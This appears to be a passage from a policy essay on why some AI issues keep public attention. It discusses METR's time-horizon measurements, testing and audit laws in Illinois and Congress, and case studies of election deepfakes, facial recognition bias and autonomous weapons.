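The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and predate a March 2026 correction that cut recent models' values by up to 20%. In the same publication, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, the horizon would triple from 320 minutes to 16 hours in 141 days, by mid-April 2026. Mythos Preview came out that month. METR added it to the chart on May 8 and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

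A test suite with few very long tasks can't measure a model that completes nearly all the shorter ones. If only five tasks took people more than 16 hours, one extra success would raise the model's success rate on them by 20 percentage points. To measure such a model, METR would need to add longer tasks and find people to spend days on each one.

The measure's failure also made news in May 2026, when the technology site The Decoder ran the headline *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. "Sixteen hours" is easy to put in a headline, and readers don't need to know how METR fits the curve. The UK institute also used METR's work. That month it estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure, which requires the model to succeed 80% of the time.

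New laws will add regular deadlines. For example, a large developer that releases four new frontier models in Illinois in 2028 will have to publish four transparency reports, review its safety framework, renew its disclosure statement and undergo an audit that year. Specialist reporters and rivals' lawyers will have new documents to read each time. Illinois can charge developers for the cost of running the law, so the work doesn't depend on voters remembering it. California's registry will also collect fees, but legislators will have to approve how the state spends them.

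### What the public wants

In surveys, four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, according to Wiblin in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. But "safety rules" could mean age limits for chatbots or tests of whether a model helps with weapons, so the figure doesn't show how many people want tests before release, who they think should run them, or whether they think a failed test should stop a release.

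People also give up little by supporting testing, since most would not notice if a new model arrived a month late. Wiblin, who wants Congress to pass strong AI laws, thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important driver of the 2026 midterm results, though testing is only one part of that issue.

Testing can't have been a prominent concern for many people, since almost nobody named technology of any kind as the country's top problem in Gallup's polls from May to July 2026. In those three months, Trump signed his order on early access, and Illinois passed its audit law and its governor signed it. Legislators plainly didn't need their voters to be thinking about audits to pass the law, which the state's Senate approved 52 to 5 and its House 110 to 0, according to NBC News figures relayed by the website anintent (2026).

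### Whether experts should want attention

Some people who work on AI policy think low public attention is an advantage. Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* that public attention makes AI policy volatile and detaches it from its merits. AI is complex and its effects spread through many systems, so people find it hard to tell what it has caused. Once AI job losses become a prominent issue, for example, people will blame AI for unemployment from any source. Politicians will then use AI to promote causes they already support, such as opposition to big corporations. Whether a policy passes will depend mostly on the mood of the country and the state of the economy.

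Leicht wants to keep only some AI issues quiet. He thinks large-scale redistribution to workers would never pass without public pressure, and that public attention is effective in blocking proposals. A coalition ranging from musicians in Nashville to listeners of a right-wing podcast helped defeat attempts to stop states from regulating AI, even though its members agreed on little else. But he thinks rules for the most advanced models need to be precise, because badly written ones could do more harm than good. He would have experts and companies settle those rules before the public takes sides.

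He accepts that this delays the public's say, but says elected representatives may try to solve a problem first and then answer for the result. He argues that companies would face harsher rules later if they refused to compromise, in response to people who say companies will block any rule the public isn't demanding. He also thinks advocates of regulation now have enough money and influence in Washington to bargain without a mass movement.

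Whittlestone worries more about governments losing interest. She recommends making a better case to officials and the public, finding measures that also serve goals such as national security, and preparing proposals for when interest returns. Her last suggestion is close to Kingdon's advice about policy windows, and Leicht also wants proposals ready in advance. Whittlestone and Leicht mainly disagree about whether advocates should try to raise public interest themselves.

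The change of emphasis after Bletchley supports Whittlestone. On Leicht's account, the quiet years should have been a good time for careful compromise. California and New York passed laws on safety plans in 2025, but neither law requires an outside audit. At the federal level, Trump revoked the duty to report test results, and his officials made the institute's purpose more business-friendly. Low public attention didn't protect the reporting duty or the institute from a change of president. The testing work that survived fits Whittlestone's second suggestion, because security officials wanted it too.

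Events in the first half of 2026 fit Leicht's view better. Officials were worried about Mythos, but the public wasn't yet paying much attention. Illinois signed its detailed audit law days before the Hugging Face attack, and California's legislators voted on their auditor registry before Jacob Coxon's resignation post spread. Expert policy seems to depend more on officials' interest than on the public's. But Illinois could pass its law only because Congress hadn't barred states from doing so, and Leicht himself credits a noisy coalition with preventing such a ban.

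Since the surge of attention in September, politicians have proposed much more than they have enacted. On October 7, Democratic senator Maria Cantwell released a framework that includes a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists proposals ranging from government-led tests to a ban on superintelligence. Leicht would expect this mix of precise and sweeping rules.

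MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a newer bill with specific requirements, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced on November 10. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate each model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release. Josh Gottheimer, the Democratic sponsor, argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

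Cooperation between the parties may already be weakening on another bill. The FRONTIER Act, which includes independent audits, began with a sponsor from each party. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that its Democratic author was rewriting it and might go ahead without her Republican partner. Public attention may have encouraged her, but her party's recent win of both houses of Congress would explain this equally well. In the same month, Democrats and Republicans in the House formed an AI safety caucus with more than two dozen members.

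Trump can veto any of these bills. Wiblin thinks Congress is unlikely to override a veto of a strong AI law at the current level of public concern, but he expects more measures to win bipartisan support as concern grows. If he is right, experts can write a testing law without public support but may need it to make testing compulsory nationwide.

### Whether testing suits the companies

Critics can argue that testing has lasted as an issue because companies find it tolerable. A test usually leaves the decision to release a model with the developer. The accord's signatories will write their own standards, and the government's testing center is also industry's main contact. Trump's order asked for a third of the early access that its earlier draft had sought. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois audit bill, Particle News reports. For companies of that size, the cost of an audit is small.

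A federal law on testing could also protect companies from stricter state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on third-party audits. The bill's Democratic author has since proposed keeping state laws that are more protective.

Testing is becoming less comfortable for AI companies. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a broader shift from self-reporting by companies to checks by outsiders. Trade groups criticised the Illinois bill over liability, standards and its effects on open-source work, so the industry was not united behind it. A rule can still be useful if a company supports it. That support may help the rule pass, and an auditor with access to internal records can still find things the company would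 have preferred to keep private.

The fines in Illinois are too small to overcome the critics' objection. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest developer the audit rule covers, and trivial for the largest. Developers may worry more about having to publish an unfavourable audit, but the state won't require the first audits until 2028, and developers can redact what they publish. The critics' case would be weaker if an outside evaluator's objections led a company to delay a model it wanted to release.

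## AI issues that lost attention

Catastrophic risk, data centers and model testing have each kept some kind of attention, but studying only the issues that lasted can't explain why they did. If issues with the same traits also faded, those traits explain very little. Election deepfakes, biased facial recognition and autonomous weapons were all once prominent, and people seem to have moved on from all three.

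### Election deepfakes in 2024

Fear of election deepfakes peaked in January 2024, when the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the biggest risk of the next two years. The Forum warned of civil unrest and of governments responding with censorship and propaganda of their own.

Also in January, voters in New Hampshire got a phone call in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, a street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1. The consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. PolitiFact adds that the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it.

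In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases in the magazine *WIRED*'s database of AI use in that year's elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. A Californian candidate with laryngitis, for instance, openly used a clone of his own voice to speak to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated that making something similar without AI, by hiring an actor or a video editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They also cite a count by the News Literacy Project, in which "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or selectively cut video, were seven times as common as AI content in the American election.

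IPIE's *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) sounds much more alarming. IPIE, an international panel of scientists who study information, examined all 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024 and found 215 incidents of generative AI use. Four-fifths of the countries had at least one, and IPIE classed 69% of the incidents as playing a harmful role.

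The two counts conflict less than they seem. Kapoor and Narayanan judged the maker's intent, while IPIE judged an incident's role in the election, largely from media reports. A chatbot that gives a voter the wrong polling date can do harm without anyone intending it. The 215 incidents were also spread across 50 countries, which is only about four per country.

Carter's *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results* reports that researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the British general election. Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* reports that they found far more in the United States, although still a moderate amount. The institute told the British Parliament that it had no conclusive evidence that such material had meaningfully affected any election result in 2024. It gave two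 main reasons: there was little of this material compared with ordinary false statements by politicians and influencers, and the people who saw it often agreed with it already.

This doesn't prove that deepfakes had no effect. Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, point out that researchers lack the data to measure the effect, partly because advertisers don't have to say when they have used AI. The alarm may also have prevented some of the harm. The R Street Institute's *Voters Should Prepare for AI Deepfakes Targeting Election Process* counted 20 states with laws on AI election misinformation, 15 of which had passed theirs in 2024. The $6 million fine for the New Hampshire call may also have deterred imitators. We can't tell from a quiet election whether the warnings were wrong or whether people acted on them.

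### Election deepfakes in 2026

At the end of 2024, election deepfakes looked likely to fade as an issue because the feared disaster hadn't happened. But the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political advertising, then found a huge increase in ads that campaigns had made or altered with AI.

| Count | AI ads identified | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| Whole 2024 election cycle | Not given | Under $50,000 |
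| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million |
| Early September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| To October 11, 2026 | 220 | $137 million |
| November 2026 | Nearly 300 | At least $187 million |

The September figures are from the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). The October and 2024 figures are from IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026). UA.News' *More than $187 million spent on AI political ads in the US* gives the final number of ads. Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) puts the increase since 2024 at more than 3,000 times.

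The real increase was probably smaller, because researchers were looking harder by then. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) describes tracking AI ads as a new line of analysis that May, so the project may have missed more of them in 2024. Its May figure was also only about 1% of what campaigns for Congress and governor had spent by then. Still, gaps in the 2024 data could not plausibly make $187 million a small change.

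Most of the ads came from candidates, parties and political groups, whereas in 2024 people had feared anonymous fakes that would fool voters just before polling day. Many of the ads were absurd, such as one that showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan Senate candidate, plotting inside a Trojan horse. Others were closer to the original fear, such as one that showed him laughing over a card that read "Death to America", next to a family photograph that the news agency AFP said was fabricated. In October only 27% of the ads carried a notice that their makers had used AI.

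It is hard to say whether any of this changed votes. The Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation of technology, concluded that AI disinformation hadn't disrupted the midterms and that voters are "quite discerning". Strategists from both parties broadly agreed about the midterms in KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), saying the ads had made little difference, though they were giving their impressions and hadn't measured the effect. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost, but Republicans lost heavily that year anyway, so their defeats don't show that the ads failed. Cato's claim about voters is more doubtful, because research that IBTimes UK cites suggests many viewers can't identify AI fakes.

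*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports tests by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, in which popular chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracies. But most couldn't recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves.

Most measures don't support the claim that concern about election deepfakes has faded. Before the midterms, *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reported in September that experts feared voters would start to doubt real footage too, and *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) covered AI attack ads again in October. About 61% of Americans were concerned that deepfakes had affected the election. About 30 states now have laws on deepfakes in campaigns, although bills in Congress have not left committee. *These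 are the top 10 risks in 2026* (Elsner, 2026) reports that misinformation was still second in the World Economic Forum's January 2026 ranking of two-year risks, which is based on a survey of leaders and experts. That ranking covers all misinformation, so it can't show how much of the worry was about AI.

Attention may have dipped in 2025, between two election years. The Cato Institute describes the fears as re-emerging as the midterms neared, but only monthly counts of news stories could confirm a fall. Even if attention did fall, it has recovered at most once since January 2024, and the issue would need a second recovery to count as durable by return. The obvious occasion for that is the 2028 American presidential election. Kapoor and Narayanan show that similar fears appeared before the 2020 election and after the release of several AI tools. They trace the worry back to retouched photographs,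 which led to a 1912 bill that would have made it a crime to edit a photograph without the subject's consent but died in the Senate.

### Biased facial recognition

In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of programs that classify people in photographs as male or female. They collected pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and sorted them by skin tone and sex. They then tested commercial products from Microsoft and IBM, and the Chinese service Face++, on the pictures. The table shows each product's error rate.

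| Product | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Each company's product was right about nine times in ten overall, but the errors fell mostly on darker-skinned women. Two of the products were wrong about them more than a third of the time, compared with half the time for a random guess.

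*Gender Shades* tested software that guesses a person's sex, whereas police use facial recognition to match a suspect's picture to a name, and these matches lead to arrests. In December 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology gave officials evidence about matching when it published tests of 189 algorithms. Many of them produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Black and Asian faces as for white ones.

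San Francisco banned its police and other city departments from using facial recognition in May 2019, and Boston followed in June 2020. Portland, Oregon, went further that September by also restricting private businesses. Within a few days of one another in June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, IBM said it would leave the general facial recognition business, Amazon stopped selling its product to police for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until there was a federal law. Amazon later extended its pause indefinitely. Buolamwini and Gebru's results had been public for more than two years by then, so the protests were the new element. In Kingdon's terms, the protests opened a policy window when the evidence and proposals already existed.

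Some governments later loosened their bans on police use of facial recognition. New Orleans passed a ban in 2020 and loosened it in 2022, when local leaders were worried about violent crime. Virginia also let its police resume limited use of the technology that year.

### Where the facial recognition issue went

Courts and regulators took up much of the debate over facial recognition. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his family because a program had wrongly matched his licence photograph to a picture of a shoplifter. He sued, and in 2024 the city agreed that its officers would not arrest anyone based only on a facial recognition match. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using the technology in its shops, saying that its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and more often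 in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has prohibited police from using live facial recognition in public places, except in cases such as the search for a missing child.

Other disputes about facial recognition concern privacy. A 2008 Illinois law lets people sue companies that collect their facial data without consent. Civil liberties groups used it to sue Clearview AI, which had built a search engine from billions of photographs on the web. In a 2022 settlement, the company agreed not to sell access to its database to most private businesses. Plaintiffs in such cases don't need to show that the software is biased, so facial recognition can stay in court even when bias is no longer part of the dispute.

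The technology also improved. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the audit later in 2018, for *Actionable Auditing*, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had dropped from 20.8% to 1.5%, and IBM's from 34.7% to 17%. Amazon, which the first audit hadn't covered, had an error rate of 31% for the same group. Being named in the first audit seems to have led Microsoft and IBM to improve their systems.

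More accurate software can still lead to wrongful arrests. Suppose a program wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, and police compare one blurred picture with 10 million licence photographs. The program will return about ten innocent people. An officer who treats the closest match as the suspect has a good chance of arresting the wrong person. Some opponents also objected to facial recognition because it could track everyone, and that objection becomes stronger as the software improves.

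It is hard to tell whether public attention to facial recognition fell, because none of the news studies described earlier counted it separately. The share of AI articles that mentioned bias of any kind fell from 25% to about 5% between two very different samples, but AI coverage grew about sixfold around ChatGPT's launch. If coverage grew from 100 articles to 600, for example, the number mentioning bias would have gone from 25 to about 30. Bias could therefore have lost most of its share of AI news without any drop in the number of articles that mentioned it.

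Stories about AI bias probably fell as a share of AI coverage, but a drop in their number is unproven. Some of the later stories were about chatbots' supposed political bias, so even if the total held steady, there could have been fewer stories about police and misidentified faces.

### Killer robots

Of these three issues, autonomous weapons seemed the most likely to hold public attention. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, whose name makes its aim clear, began in 2013. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Its signatories included many AI researchers, as well as Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Two years later *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones hunt students, spread widely online. By then, governments had been discussing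 the weapons for several years under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

In polls that Ipsos carried out for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in more than 25 countries, 61% of respondents opposed lethal autonomous weapons in 2018, and the same share did around the end of 2020. The polls asked about the weapons directly, so they show concern but not whether people thought about the issue unprompted. There is little sign that it ever ranked high among the public's priorities, so it may be wrong to say that it faded. Campaigners, diplomats and some researchers kept it at the middle level of Hilgartner and Bosk's hierarchy of social problems.

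Two things help to explain why autonomous weapons didn't get more public attention. The people most at risk live in war zones, far from most of the voters the campaign wanted to reach. The issue also becomes technical in negotiations, because anyone can have an opinion on whether a machine should decide to kill, but diplomats have to define what counts as deciding. For decades, armies have used missiles that home in on radar signals, and these also pick their targets in a sense.

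Autonomous weapons have also lacked a clear focusing event. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones able to attack without a data link to an operator. News outlets described this as perhaps the first time a killer robot had hunted people, but the panel didn't establish that the drones had chosen their own targets on that occasion or had killed anyone. Footage of a drone strike looks the same whether a person or a program chose the target, so people can't see what happened without an investigation, as they can with an oil spill.

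The venue also produces little news. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 member states can block a decision. The talks in Geneva have mostly ended with an agreement to talk again, whereas a town meeting on a data center ends with a yes or a no. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports a vote in the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, but those resolutions create no binding rules.

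### Autonomous weapons in 2025 and 2026

Official activity increased in these two years. The General Assembly held its first consultations on autonomous weapons in New York in May 2025, and the convention's members met in Geneva for a review conference from November 16, 2026. Deen (2026) reports in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that armies were by then using increasingly autonomous drones in Ukraine, Lebanon, Iran and elsewhere, and that UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked delegates for a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

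UN talks on autonomous weapons ended without the treaty Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted. On November 21, negotiators agreed only to seek an accord by 2028, without saying whether it would be binding. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty, that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed one, and that Russian objections over procedure had forced the cancellation of several meetings that week. The Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference called the mandate a "concrete result". According to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief thought it was significant but less than Guterres had hoped for, and campaigners complained that there was still no clear path to a treaty after 13 years of discussion.

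The Cato Institute describes autonomous lethal weapons and surveillance as the central issues in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, and thinks both parties might agree on limits. American reporters can cover a dispute between a well-known AI company and the military as a domestic story, unlike a conference in Geneva.

Officials and specialist reporters certainly paid more attention to the issue, but there is no evidence that interest revived among the wider public. During 2026, almost nobody told Gallup that any kind of technology was the country's top problem, and the AI worries that pollsters measured that autumn were mainly about jobs, hacking and dependence on AI. People may well have followed the drone war in Ukraine closely without thinking of it as an AI issue.

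### Five ways to fade

An issue can drop out of the news for very different reasons, and article counts will look much the same for all of them. Other evidence can help tell these reasons apart.

| Why the issue faded | What we should find | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| The feared harm did not appear | Few incidents after the alarm | Possibly election deepfakes, after 2024 |
| Someone partly solved the problem | The measured harm falls | Facial recognition, in its error rates |
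| Another issue displaced it | It loses attention to a rival while the problem stays the same | Possibly facial recognition, after ChatGPT |
| Institutions absorbed it | News falls while laws, lawsuits or official meetings continue | Facial recognition and autonomous weapons |
| People renamed it | The old term declines and a new term for the same thing grows | Autonomous weapons, now often just "drones" |

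The reason an issue faded also suggests whether and when it will return. If the expected harm didn't occur, the issue should return as soon as the harm does, as election deepfakes did when campaigns began to use AI openly. If someone solved the problem, the issue should stay out of public attention. If institutions took over the issue, it should return briefly whenever they have something to decide, such as a settlement in Detroit or a vote in Geneva.

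The absorption explanation has the best support, because it also fits deepfakes. The R Street Institute counted 20 states with deepfake laws, and about 30 now have them. But institutions can absorb an issue without doing much about it. Official attention lasted both in Detroit and in the international talks on autonomous weapons. Detroit's police now have to follow new rules on arrests, but no treaty restricts the weapons after 13 years of talks.

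Displacement by other AI news is the hardest explanation to show. Bias's share of AI news fell around the time ChatGPT arrived, but facial recognition software was also improving and city bans were already in place. To show displacement, a researcher would need monthly counts of stories about facial recognition alone, and would have to check that they fell when other AI news surged, in places where the software and the rules hadn't changed.

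An issue can seem to fade when only its name has changed. Reporters wrote about "deepfakes" and "disinformation" in 2024, but by 2026 many headlines were about "AI ads", so a search for only the older terms would undercount the 2026 coverage. Similarly, a search for "killer robots" that finds less than in 2015 would undercount current coverage, because reporters now write about real weapons by name.

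### Do simple issues last?

All three issues are simple by the standard set out earlier, since nobody needs training to object to a forged speech, the arrest of the wrong man or a machine that decides whom to kill. But simplicity was not enough to keep all three returning to general news. On simplicity alone, autonomous weapons should have done best. That issue had the plainest slogan and some of the most famous supporters, yet the case that it ever held mass attention is the weakest of the three.

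One defence of the simplicity explanation is that expert backing was uneven. Researchers openly disagreed about whether AI would disrupt elections, and the report *Don't Panic Yet* argues that other factors, such as politicians' willingness to lie, mattered much more in 2023 and 2024. This fits the explanation's prediction that simple issues on which experts disagree get large spikes of attention. But uneven backing doesn't explain why autonomous weapons lost attention, since thousands of AI researchers supported a ban.

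Election deepfakes, unlike killer robots, had a regular occasion for news coverage. Americans hold national elections every two years, and each one gives reporters a date by which something might go wrong. *Don't Panic Yet* also lists the attention economy and political opportunism among the reasons for the alarm, and both are strongest near an election. Wrongful arrests happen at irregular intervals, and many become public only when someone sues. The convention on conventional weapons, where countries discuss killer robots, holds a review conference about every five years, and few voters follow it.

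Simplicity therefore seems to help an issue return to the news once an event prompts coverage, since editors can run the story without explaining it again, but it doesn't create such events. Three cases can't show how often simple issues fade, especially when they were picked because they seemed to have faded. A better test would list every AI worry that appeared in the press in a given year, such as 2018, classify each as simple or technical using only that year's articles, and track them all under every name they later acquired.
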